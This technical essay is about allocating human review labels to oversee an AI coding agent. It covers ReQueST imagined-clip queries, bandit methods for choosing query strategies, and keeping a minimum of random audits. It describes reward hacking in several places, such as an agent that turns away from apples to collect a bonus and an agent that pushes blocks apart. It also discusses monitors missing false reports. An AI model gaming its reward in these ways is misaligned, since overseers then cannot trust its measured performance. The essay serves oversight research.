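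$$\frac{w_q(\hat A_q + \kappa_q)}{c_q n_q^2},$$

where $w_q$ is the question's importance and $n_q$ the number of human answers so far. If two equally important questions have ten answers each and variances of 4 and 1, another answer is worth about 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second, ignoring the margin. The first question keeps getting labels until it has twice as many as the second, which is the square-root rule. The margin is largest for questions with few answers, so one that looked easy by chance gets another look.

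In simulations with 100 questions that varied widely in difficulty, the learning method needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human labels to match the error of an equal split across questions, for equal-split budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Both methods used the AI predictions in the same way, so the reduction came from the allocation alone. With 2,000 labels, the learning method's error was 24.3% lower than the equal split's when difficulty varied most, but only 2.7% lower when the questions were almost equally difficult.

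In the real survey, GPT-4.1-mini imitated each of the more than 2,000 respondents. The saving was only 2.5% to 4.5% when the equal-share budget was at least 2,000 labels. On 21 of the 68 questions, the AI gave the same answer for everyone, so its predictions could not reduce the need for human answers. People also changed their answers between two waves of the survey, and no predictor can remove that variation. The savings might be greater for a company whose questions also differ in importance and cost. When Ye and colleagues artificially added such differences and correlated them with question difficulty, the error was up to 40% lower than with equal shares.

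On the real survey, equal shares did better than the program when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. The program did worse mainly because of 25 yes-or-no questions. If nearly all of the early answers to one of them happened to agree, its estimated variance fell, and the program switched to other questions while the estimate for that one was still wrong.

Rare failures are an extreme case of this. Suppose the coding company doesn't know its failure rates and starts with a proportional split. About 39% of the time, the 950 routine reviews would contain no failures. In that case, the observed variance would be zero, and Neyman's formula, applied literally, would give routine actions no reviews the following week, even though 950 routine actions fail every week. A cautious company could replace the observed failure rate of zero with the rule-of-three upper limit, 3/950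 or 0.32%. If it had correctly estimated the privileged failure rate at 5%, the next week's split would be about 830 routine reviews and 170 privileged ones.

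## Splitting queries equally in the ReQueST experiments

Neyman's rule can divide reviews among strata because every review contributes to the same estimate. When the labels are for training a reward model, there is no comparable rule for weighing a doubtful case against a novel one. The simplest alternative is an equal split among the kinds of query. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* with the ReQueST algorithm (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). In each round, ReQueST creates one query of each of four kinds, collects the labels and retrains the reward model. Reddy and colleagues also dropped each kind in turn to measure its contribution, which makes their work an early direct test of a mixture of query strategies.

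ReQueST addresses a safety problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A robot that learns this way may have to drive into a ditch before anyone can label driving into ditches as bad. ReQueST instead shows the user imagined behaviour to label, so the reward model can learn that driving into ditches is bad before the robot moves.

### Four queries per round

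ReQueST first needs a generative model, which Reddy and colleagues trained mostly on recordings of an agent acting at random. One part of the model produces plausible starting situations, and another, the *dynamics model*, predicts what follows each action. Together they assign a probability $p_\phi(\tau)$ to any clip $\tau$, a sequence of situations and actions.

The user labels each step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, which in a car-racing game was 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the networks on average give a step a 50% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward $\hat R$ is 4.8.

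Four acquisition functions then score possible clips. The first measures uncertainty:

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps, $m$ the number of networks, $p_i$ the prediction of network $i$ and $\bar p$ their average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The inner average equals the BALD score described earlier.

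The next two functions look for the highest and lowest predicted reward:

$$J_+(\tau) = \sum_{\text{steps}} \hat R, \qquad J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau).$$

If the clip with the highest predicted reward is actually bad, its labels correct a mistake that an agent could otherwise exploit (*reward hacking*). The clip with the lowest predicted reward adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are usually scarce in the training data.

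The last function measures novelty. Let $D$ be the set of labelled clips and $f(s)$ the embedding of situation $s$:

$$J_n(\tau) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau' \in D} \frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|}\sum_{s \in \tau,\; s' \in \tau'} e^{-\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert}.$$

Core-set selection uses the distance to the nearest labelled case, but this formula averages over all of them, so it can rate an exact copy of a labelled clip as more novel than a new clip. Suppose there are 100 labelled clips of one step each. A copy of one of them that is far from the other 99 scores −0.010, while a new clip at a distance of 2 from ten of them, and far from the rest, scores −0.014.

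$J_u$ produces uncertainty-seeking queries and $J_n$ novelty-seeking ones. $J_+$ produces adversarial queries, because it searches for behaviour that fools the reward model. $J_-$ is also closest to adversarial, because it looks for unsafe behaviour, though the user may only confirm that the reward model was right. The equal split therefore gives half of the clips to adversarial search, a quarter each to uncertainty and novelty, and none to typical behaviour, which appears only in a few labelled demonstrations at the start.

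If the coding company copied this split, its reviewers would see 250 actions the monitors disagree on, 250 they rate best, 250 they rate worst and 250 unlike anything already labelled. Unlike ReQueST, which makes up its own examples, the company would be choosing among real actions.

### Realistic and informative clips

An invented clip can score very well and still be useless because it shows something impossible. ReQueST limits this by choosing the clip that maximises

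$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $J$ is any of the four functions and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a plausible clip has $J = 0.2$ and a log-probability of −2, while a strange one has $J = 0.6$ and a log-probability of −10. The strange clip wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.05, and the plausible one wins if it is above.

The best value was different in each of the three tasks that Reddy and colleagues used:

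- **Handwritten digits.** A classifier started with the digits 5 to 9 from the MNIST collection and faced a test on 0 to 4. Somewhat unrealistic images helped, and an intermediate $\lambda$ worked best. The generative model had already seen all ten digits, so it could produce the missing ones.
- **Navigation.** An agent had to reach a goal in a square and avoid a trap. In training it started in the corner near the goal, and in the test it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. Each query showed a single step, and a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side, so no realistic query could show the trap. With $\lambda = 0$, the program could place the agent anywhere.
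- **Car Racing.** The agent saw images of a track from above and earned reward for covering new road without driving onto the grass. Training and test conditions were the same, and users would have struggled to interpret unrealistic images. The best setting was the strictest one, written $\lambda = \infty$, in which every clip had to follow the dynamics model.

The navigation result is less informative than the other two because Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes and designed the task to favor $\lambda = 0$. Still, the pattern makes sense for the coding company. Invented transcripts of unfamiliar work are most useful when the agent is about to take on such work, and they help only if reviewers can still tell what the agent did.

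### Results with simulated users

A program with access to the true rewards supplied every label in these experiments, and each result is an average over three random seeds. The experiments mainly compared ReQueST with two methods that used labels of real behaviour from the training environment. The agent acted at random in one method and pursued high reward under the current reward model in the other.

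In navigation, ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. The other two methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows ReQueST's agent reaching the goal in roughly 60–80% of trials, so it sometimes missed the goal even though it avoided the trap. In Car Racing, ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

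Much of the gap in navigation comes from the task's design. The comparison methods could label only what the agent encountered, and an agent starting beside the goal almost never reached the trap. Reddy and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test of the four acquisition functions, in which the comparison method drew random clips from the generative model. In navigation, these were random positions from anywhere in the square. ReQueST still did much better in Car Racing, but in the other two tasks its main advantage was learning from fewer labels.

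When test conditions matched training conditions, labelling real behaviour worked at least as well as ReQueST in both navigation and digit recognition. Labels for unfamiliar situations are of little use if those situations never arise. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the real clips, which were repetitive and seldom showed the car leaving the road. Labelling ordinary cases seems to be enough when they include the failures that matter, but they are unlikely to include them for a coding agent that makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 actions.

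### Dropping one kind of query

Reddy and colleagues then ran an *ablation*, removing one acquisition function at a time and splitting the queries equally among the rest. For digit recognition, they used only uncertainty and novelty, because the other two functions make little sense for a single classification.

| Kind of query dropped | Handwritten digits | Navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
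| Most uncertain | Worse | Worse | Smaller effect |
| Highest predicted reward | Not used | No harm | Smaller effect |
| Lowest predicted reward | Not used | No harm | Largest loss |
| Most novel | Worse early, better later | No harm | Smaller effect |

With digits, uncertainty-seeking queries produced ambiguous but recognisable images, such as a shape between two numerals. Novelty-seeking queries were useful at first, but later ones kept showing the same few digits. These later images were far from the labelled ones according to the formula, but looked much like them. This may be partly because the formula averages the distances, which allows near-copies to score well.

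In Car Racing, the lowest-reward clips showed the car driving straight onto the grass, which it rarely did otherwise. The most novel clips showed it standing still, because it was moving in most of the training data. The reward model can't have learned much about driving from those stationary clips.

The navigation results are harder to interpret. The first highest-reward queries went to the far corner of the square. In the demonstrations, the agent had moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The simulated user labelled the far corner as neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it. Yet dropping the highest-reward queries did no harm, probably because the novelty-seeking queries also went to the corners. When two strategies can find the same mistake, removing either one alone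 makes it seem unnecessary, even if removing both would do serious harm.

The scoring may also have understated their value. The navigation ablation measured the reward model's accuracy at positions spread evenly over the square. A false reward in one small area barely lowers that score, but an agent looking for reward might go straight there.

When strategies overlap, one query can sometimes serve both. Reddy and colleagues suggested combining their functions but did not test it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does something similar for language models by searching for responses that have a high predicted reward but on which two reward models strongly disagree. The researchers added about 1,000 of these to the training data as examples of bad responses, and after two rounds the same attack no longer worked. They needed no human labels because they assumed the responses were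 bad, but any good responses among them would have trained the reward model incorrectly.

An ablation also can't determine the best share for each strategy. In the earlier example with square-root returns, dropping typical cases and dividing the reviews equally among the other three strategies would raise the total value from 142 to 146, so an ablation would make typical cases look useless. But the best split includes a few of them and has a total value of 158, compared with 155 for the best split without them. Similarly, novelty-seeking queries could have done harm later in the digits task because half of the queries was too large a share, and a few might still have helped.

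Reddy and colleagues didn't compare equal shares with unequal ones, so their results don't show that an equal split is best. But they do give a reason to split equally when nobody knows which strategy will matter. Uncertainty mattered most in two tasks and the lowest predicted reward in the third, and an equal split gave at least a quarter of the queries to each. If only one of four strategies is useful, an equal split needs four times as many queries as using that strategy alone, but using only the wrong strategy could mean never learning what matters.

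The change over time in the digits task is evidence against keeping any split fixed. Newer methods, such as the one in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), adjust the split after each round.

### Human raters in 3D environments

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, first spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to provide data for the dynamics model. Contractors then spent another 10 hours rating imagined clips, drawing a curve for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

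This study split its queries unequally. The first 500 clips came from random actions, followed by 100 with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest. Random clips made up 71% of the total and took 80% of the rating time. The study used no uncertainty-seeking or novelty-seeking queries. Starting with random clips makes sense because an untrained reward model can't usefully predict which clips are best or worst.

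In the version with the cliff edge, ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of these falls were contractors' mistakes during exploration. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one, and the standard agent ate all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. In another version, the distance between two blocks set the reward signal. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high, and only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

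These results show that the general method can work with human labels. They provide much less evidence about the split, because none of the comparisons left out the highest-reward or lowest-reward clips. Performance levelled off at about 250 rated clips, so much of the rating may have been unnecessary. But the smaller datasets mixed random and targeted clips, so it is unclear which kind was in excess.

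Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, which was a clear weakness. When contractors used the three labels from the original study, the agent could barely eat one apple reliably. The curves worked better because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple. More informative labels can therefore make up for some of what random selection misses, but only in tasks where partial progress is visible.

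Targeted queries also missed a form of reward hacking. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for eating it. The agent received this bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, so it sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The search for the highest-reward clips could not find this trick because it used the learned reward without the bonus. The coding company could make the same mistake if it trained its agent on the monitors' ratings plus a bonus for passing tests, but searched only for actions that fooled the monitors.

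Poor image quality also made rating harder. Apples flickered in and out of view, and contractors had instructions to give a neutral rating when a clip was too blurred to understand. Rahtz and colleagues thought the design of their dynamics model was probably the main limit. Simulators have since improved. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used a video model to evaluate robots, including in situations unlike its training data. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), people judged whether a robot succeeded in imagined clips, and the robot then trained on the successes. Simulation is less of a problem for coding agents, because a company can often run them in a copy of a real repository.

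### Clips made by a person

A person can also create the clips, without an acquisition function. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested this against ReQueST in Car Racing with real human labels. A user drove in the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes unsafely on purpose, and then labelled random clips from the recording.

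The user's clips scored 25.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's, even though ReQueST had a function specifically for novelty. Agents trained on the user's clips also earned more reward, but the evidence for this is weak ($p = 0.06$, with ten test runs per method). They drove onto the grass about as often as agents trained on ReQueST's clips. However, ReQueST covered a few situations that the user missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with clips made by a person and adding a round or two of automated search to fill the gaps.

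The difference in time was much larger. ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each clip, so its best model required about four hours of waiting, plus 102 minutes of labelling. The best model from the user's own clips took five minutes of driving and 61 minutes of labelling. Faster computers could shorten the wait, but ReQueST could not create every clip in advance, because each round depends on labels from the one before.

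The number of queries also may not reflect how much work they take. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, note that ReQueST needs a label for every situation in a clip, while comparing two whole clips takes a single answer. In the tests by Kazantzidis and colleagues, one label took 1.7 seconds, so the 49 labels for a typical ReQueST clip took about 80 seconds. Comparing two shorter clips took about seven seconds. After the first 20 minutes, comparisons also produced better driving than the three labels did for the same amount of user time.

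## Bandit algorithms that adjust the split

An equal split makes sense when nobody knows which strategy will matter, but after a few weeks the company has results to use. A *bandit algorithm* divides trials among options while learning which give the highest rewards. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler faces the same conflict between exploration and exploitation. For the coding company, each query strategy is one *arm*. Every week a program chooses an arm or a mixture of arms, and reviewers label the selected cases. The program then computes a reward for each arm and uses the rewards to make its next choice.

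A label has no obvious reward, so the company has to define one for the bandit algorithm to maximize. It could reward a strategy for improving the monitors or for finding failures. The algorithm will then shift reviews towards strategies that earn that reward, even if other reviews are valuable for a different reason.

### Accuracy as the reward

Hsu and Lin's *Active Learning by Learning* (2015) introduced ALBL, an early method for choosing among query strategies. ALBL keeps a weight for every strategy and turns the weights into probabilities, none of which may fall below a fixed minimum. It draws one strategy, gets a label for one case, retrains the classifier and computes a reward. It then divides the reward by the probability of its choice, so that rarely tried strategies aren't at a disadvantage. A high reward raises the strategy's weight. If two strategies would have picked the same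 case, both get credit.

The updating rule, Exp4.P, comes from *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010). It assumes no pattern in how rewards change over time, which suits a model that is still learning. Its guarantee concerns *regret*, the amount by which the algorithm's total reward falls short of what the best single strategy would have earned. With $K$ possible actions, $N$ strategies and $T$ choices, the regret is very likely to be at most on the order of

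$$\sqrt{K\,T \ln N}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the company chooses among four strategies once a week for a year, this comes to about 17 out of a possible 52, ignoring constant factors, which is too loose a guarantee to be of much use. If the company chose separately for each of the year's 52,000 reviews, the figure would be about 540, or 1% of the possible total, but the company would have to retrain the monitors and compute a reward after every review.

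ALBL's reward is the classifier's estimated accuracy. The share of labelled cases that the classifier gets right would be a biased estimate, because the strategies chose those cases. Hsu and Lin therefore use the same correction as the Horvitz-Thompson estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t}{q_t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases in the pool, $c_t$ is 1 if the classifier is right about the case chosen at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_t$ is the program's probability of choosing that case. Every case needs some chance of being chosen, so Hsu and Lin always include random selection as an arm.

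In a pool of a million actions, almost the whole reward comes from random selection. Suppose the program uses random selection 10% of the time and the uncertainty queue 40% of the time. A randomly drawn action had a one in 10 million chance of selection, so a correct prediction on it adds $10/T$ to the estimate. A correct prediction on the most uncertain action adds $0.0000025/T$. If the program made 1,000 choices, the estimated accuracy would depend almost entirely on about 100 random reviews. Such uneven weights also make the estimate noisy. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use similar weights to train classifiers and obtain their guarantees by controlling the variance.

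Hsu and Lin tested ALBL on six small datasets, with three active-learning strategies and random selection as its arms. They compared it with the best arm at each of seven stages. In those 42 comparisons, ALBL did significantly better three times and significantly worse twice, with no clear difference in the other 37. It beat the worst arm 25 times and never lost to it. Fixed mixtures of two strategies were harder to choose, since the best ratio was 6:4 on one dataset and 4:6 on another. On the first of these, a strategy that started out worst later overtook the equal mixture.

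ALBL has done much worse with neural networks. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, found that on ten image datasets it did about as well as picking a strategy at random each time. They point out that a neural network usually gets nearly all of its own training examples right, so the estimated accuracy is close to perfect whichever strategy chose them. Hsu and Lin's proof that the estimate is unbiased applies to a fixed classifier, but ALBL scores each classifier on examples the classifier has just trained on. The company could avoid this problem by scoring its monitors on separate labels, though those labels would also use up reviews.

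### Thompson sampling

Zhang and colleagues' own method, TAILOR, gives a reward for each label instead of each new version of the model. A label earns more if its class is rare among the labels so far. With $C$ classes, and $m_i$ existing labels in class $i$, a new label in that class earns

$$r = \frac{1}{C\,\max(1, m_i)}.$$

If the company has labelled 980 actions as acceptable and 20 as failures, the reward is 0.025 for finding another failure and about 0.0005 for another acceptable action. This reward would favour whichever strategy finds the most failures.

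TAILOR chooses strategies by *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933. For each strategy, it keeps a probability distribution over how often that strategy produces each class. To fill each place in the next batch, it draws a random value from every distribution and uses the strategy with the best draw. A strategy with a poor but short record has a wide distribution, so TAILOR still chooses it sometimes.

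In an earlier example, reviewers found 30 failures in 400 uncertainty-seeking queries and none in 20 novelty-seeking ones. If the program started with the same assumptions about both strategies, novelty would now win about 19% of the draws, so it would get about 190 of the next 1,000 reviews. If those 190 reviews also found nothing, novelty would win almost no draws the week after. The company therefore keeps testing the strategy after 20 unsuccessful queries, but not indefinitely.

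Zhang and colleagues used ten or twenty batches of 500 to 10,000 images, with tens to hundreds of strategies to choose from. On nine of the ten datasets, TAILOR was about as accurate as the best single strategy, or better. On a collection of celebrity photographs, it was more accurate than any single strategy because it combined several. It was less accurate than the best single strategy on Caltech256, an object-recognition dataset with 256 classes, perhaps because it moved on to rare classes while the common ones still needed more examples. All ten datasets had unequal class sizes, so rewarding rare classes suited them. A coding agent's failures are also rare, but the reward is the same for the fiftieth near-copy of one failure as for the first example of another kind, if both are labelled "failure".

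### Rewards that change as the model learns

The best query strategy may change as labeling proceeds. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Active Learning*, checked this by computing how much each available label would have improved a classifier at every step. On a dataset of liver patients, choosing cases from dense regions worked better at first and choosing uncertain cases worked better later. The rewards also shrank as the classifier improved, so a strategy that did well in the first few rounds could build up such a large total reward that an ordinary bandit algorithm would barely respond when another strategy became better.

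Their remedy is to reset all the weights at regular intervals, every ten labels in their tests. The best interval depends on how much the rewards drift. In their analysis, if the total drift is eight times as large, the program should reset four times as often. Resetting discards useful evidence along with the outdated, so TAILOR instead multiplies its old evidence by 0.9 after each batch. Evidence from ten batches ago then counts for about 35% of its original value. The discounting also widens the distribution of a strategy that the program has stopped using, so the program may try it again.

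*AutoDiscover* (Vares, 2025) applied discounted Thompson sampling to a task that resembles oversight: screening abstracts for medical literature reviews. Researchers have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few relevant studies, and the program chose among nine strategies for deciding which abstract a person should read next. In replays of 26 completed reviews, it found relevant studies earlier on average than random reading or common tools with one fixed strategy. The right answers were already known, so the replays involved no new human judgements.

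A *contextual* bandit estimates how rewards will change. *CAAL* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a line that predicts each strategy's reward from the number of labels so far, using only recent rounds. It then picks the strategy with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty. In tests with two strategies on four small datasets, ALBL kept using each about half the time, while CAAL moved towards the better one. The gains were modest. On the liver data with batches of ten, CAAL reached an average of 96.2% of the performance possible with all labels, compared with 95.4% for ALBL and 97.1% for the better strategy alone.

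Yin and colleagues take the reward from a control group of randomly chosen, labelled cases. They argue that an organisation needs such a group anyway to know how well its model works. Nguyen, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning*, instead repeatedly hide part of the labelled data and measure the error on the hidden part. This takes no extra labels, but it measures error only on cases that the program chose. If most of the coding company's labels came from its uncertainty queue, the reward would measure how well the monitors handle doubtful actions, not ordinary ones.

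In another method, Nguyen and colleagues' program scores each case for both novelty and uncertainty and learns how much weight to give each score. The bandit version chooses among only three weights, because each additional weight would need its own trials and could use up the labelling budget. A more flexible version could choose any weight but never settled on one.

SelectAL, from *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, tests strategies on labels that the company already has. Each strategy picks a small set of labelled cases to remove, typically 5%, and the program retrains the model without them. The strategy whose removed cases hurt the model most gets the whole next batch. In the underlying theory, the labelled set as a whole should usually be a mixture, but each small batch should come from one strategy. For example, if the ideal set of 50,000 labels has 10,000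 typical cases and the company has only 8,000, the next 1,000 labels should all be typical cases. This works if the program correctly identifies what is missing, but a mistake wastes the whole batch.

### Dividing each batch with FractAL

*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, published in October 2026, introduces FractAL, which gives every strategy a share of each batch. FractAL is meant for settings with few rounds and large batches, such as laboratory experiments that take weeks but test hundreds of genes at once. A company that retrains its monitors once a week on 1,000 new labels is in a similar position.

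FractAL needs to know how much each strategy's labels helped, even though the model trained on all of them together. It uses an *influence function*, which estimates how the model's error on a separate validation set would change if certain training examples counted slightly more. The reward for strategy $k$ is

$$r_k = g_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \bar g_k.$$

Here $\bar g_k$ is the average gradient of the training loss on the strategy's newest examples, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying $\bar g_k$ by $H^{-1}$ estimates how far the model would move if those examples had more weight. Multiplying the result by $g_{\text{val}}$ estimates how much that movement would reduce the validation loss.

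Suppose a model has one parameter, with $H = 2$ and $g_{\text{val}} = 0.4$, so lowering the parameter would reduce the validation loss. If one strategy's examples have an average gradient of 0.3, giving them more weight would lower the parameter, and the reward is $0.4 \times 0.3 / 2 = 0.06$. If another strategy's average gradient is −0.1, giving its examples more weight would raise the parameter and the validation loss, so its reward is −0.02.

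A neural network has far too many parameters for the full calculation, so FractAL applies it only to the last layer. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, its ranking of strategies had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with a ranking from retraining the model without each strategy's labels. Influence functions can be unreliable in deep networks, but they seem to have ranked the strategies well enough in these tests.

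The rewards are noisy, especially for a strategy with few labels, so FractAL averages each new reward with the previous average:

$$\bar r_k^{\,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar r_k^{\,t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_k^{\,t}.$$

Next, it divides these averages by the largest of them in absolute value, giving scaled rewards $s_k$ between −1 and 1. If $p_k$ is the strategy's current share, the new share before any minimum is

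$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{3 s_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{3 s_j}}.$$

The last step guarantees each of the $K$ strategies at least one case in a batch of $B$:

$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{K}{B}\Big) q_k + \frac{1}{B}.$$

Suppose the coding company starts with 250 reviews for each strategy. The scaled rewards are 1 for uncertainty-seeking queries, 0.5 for adversarial ones, 0 for novelty-seeking ones and −0.5 for random audits. The exponentials are 20.09, 4.48, 1 and 0.22. Dividing each by their total, 25.79, gives shares of 77.9%, 17.4%, 3.9% and 0.9%. After the adjustment for the minimum, the strategies get about 777, 174, 40 and 10 reviews.

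Because the rewards are scaled, only their relative sizes matter. If all four had been a thousand times smaller, the new split would be the same. This keeps the updates from shrinking as the monitors improve, one of the problems Pang and colleagues identified. But in a week when no strategy helped the monitors improve, meaningless differences in the rewards could still shift hundreds of reviews. Averaging over several weeks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

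### How well FractAL works

The CIFAR-10 experiment trained a new image classifier in each of ten rounds, with 500 labels per batch. One version offered three strategies: random selection, core-set and the coverage method ProbCover. The other added five more.

| Method | Accuracy, three strategies | Accuracy, eight strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Best single strategy (ProbCover) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| FractAL | 70.2% | 69.8% |
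| Random selection | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| SelectAL | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| Equal split | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| ALBL | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Worst single strategy (core-set) | 58.7% | 58.7% |

With three strategies, an equal split did worse than random selection because a third of its labels came from core-set, which performed very poorly on this task. FractAL reduced core-set's share almost to zero and gave most of the budget to ProbCover. It still finished a percentage point below ProbCover alone, which is roughly the loss from not knowing the best strategy at the start.

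The study used seven set-ups, including three prediction tasks with numerical answers and two with data on gene activity. FractAL beat random selection on all seven. The equal split and every other adaptive method tested did worse than random selection on at least one. On a scale where 0 matches random selection and 1 matches the best single strategy, FractAL averaged 0.69, SelectAL 0.37 and the equal split 0.23.

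That result makes the older methods look worse than they were. Nearly all their losses came from the two CIFAR-10 set-ups. On the other five, every method beat random selection, except one loss by AutoAL, which trains two extra networks to combine the strategies' scores. The comparison left out TAILOR, which can also divide a batch among strategies.

The best single strategy varied by task, and nobody could have picked it in advance. Core-set was the worst for CIFAR-10 but the best for both gene tasks. ProbCover was the best for CIFAR-10 and two of the numerical tasks, but the worst for the third numerical task. FractAL didn't always identify the best strategies either. On the three numerical tasks, its highest-ranked pair overlapped with the best pair by 52% to 58%, compared with 50% by chance. Its predictions were still better than random selection's.

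Two further comparisons help to explain FractAL's advantage. When FractAL gave each whole batch to the strategy with the highest reward, it did worse on five of the seven set-ups and about the same on the other two. This is some evidence for splitting batches, contrary to SelectAL's theory. Another method, SCRiBLe, also split each batch but used only the total validation error, which doesn't show which strategy helped. On CIFAR-10, SCRiBLe did no better than an equal split.

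No method beat the best single strategy on any setup, so the strategies did not seem to complement one another. TAILOR's success on the celebrity photographs shows that strategies sometimes do. The coding company has more reason to expect complementary strategies, because its strategies find different kinds of cases. For example, an uncertainty queue will never pick the false reports that all five monitors rate as trustworthy.

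The results also don't count the validation labels, which would use part of a human oversight budget. FractAL's validation set for CIFAR-10 had 1,024 labelled images, more than twice as many as a batch. Labelling that many actions would use more than a week of the coding company's reviews. At a failure rate of 0.345%, 1,024 random actions would include only three or four failures, so a reward based on them would mostly measure how well the monitors recognise acceptable work. Adding failures from riskier groups, weighted to correct for their selection, would make the reward more informative.

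### A minimum number of random audits

In the worked example, a single update cut random audits from 250 reviews to 10. Random audits are likely to receive a low reward because most find routine work from which the monitors learn little, and the reward doesn't include the value of measurement. A bandit rewarded for learning can therefore leave too few reviews for measurement even when it works as intended.

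Ten clean audits show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%, according to the exact version of the rule of three. If the rewards were the same the following week, the company's audits would fall to one. The table shows how different minimums would change this. Totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Rule | Uncertainty | Adversarial | Novelty | Random audits | Upper limit if all audits are clean |
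|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1.2% |
| FractAL, first update | 777 | 174 | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| FractAL, second update | 947 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 95% |
| Minimum of 100 per strategy, first update | 567 | 204 | 123 | 105 | 2.8% |
| 300 audits set aside, first update | 549 | 123 | 28 | 300 | 1.0% |

FractAL's minimum of one case keeps every strategy available for selection. It barely helps measure a strategy's error rate, since even 52 weekly audits with no errors would leave an upper limit of 5.6%. Raising the minimum to 100 for every strategy fixes most of this problem, but it also guarantees 100 reviews to strategies that may deserve fewer.

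A simpler approach is for the company to decide how precise an estimate it needs, set aside enough random audits to get it, and let the bandit divide the remaining reviews. In the example, setting aside 300 audits leaves the uncertainty queue with 549 reviews instead of 777. With the square-root returns used earlier, this 29% cut would reduce the strategy's value by only 16%.

The audits can also supply the bandit's reward. ALBL's estimate of accuracy relies on random selection, CAAL's reward comes from a random control group, and FractAL requires a validation set that represents the cases the model will face. If the company uses its 300 weekly audits as validation data, it can use the same reviews to estimate the failure rate and see which strategies are improving the monitors. If the monitors train on those labels, the reward will have the same flaw as ALBL's.

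Designers could also reward the bandit for narrowing the estimate of the failure rate, as researchers have tried with bandits for choosing tax audits. Both approaches require a judgement about how much precision is worth, but managers can more easily see and debate a minimum number of audits.

### Failures as the reward

A company that mainly wants to find serious failures can give the algorithm a larger reward for finding them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) did this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* with an AI agent that handled airline bookings. Each of 70 scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a reservation, was an arm, and the algorithm chose which to run next. A failure scored 5 points if the task involved an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it changed a record, and 1 if it only looked something up.

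The program used Thompson sampling. It drew a plausible failure rate for every scenario, multiplied it by the scenario's points and ran the scenario with the highest result. For example, a 5-point irreversible task that had failed once in three trials would average 2 points (0.4 × 5), while a 1-point lookup that had failed nine times in ten would average 0.83. A simple statistical model also predicted failure rates from features of the task, such as whether it involved a payment, which gave the program estimates for scenarios it had not yet run.

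Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this by replaying 824 recorded trials. The uniform split ran all scenarios equally often.

| Number of trials | Points, uniform split | Points, Thompson sampling | Highest possible | Ratio of points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 215 | 250 | 5.0 |
| 700 | 858 | 1,054 | 1,057 | 1.16 |

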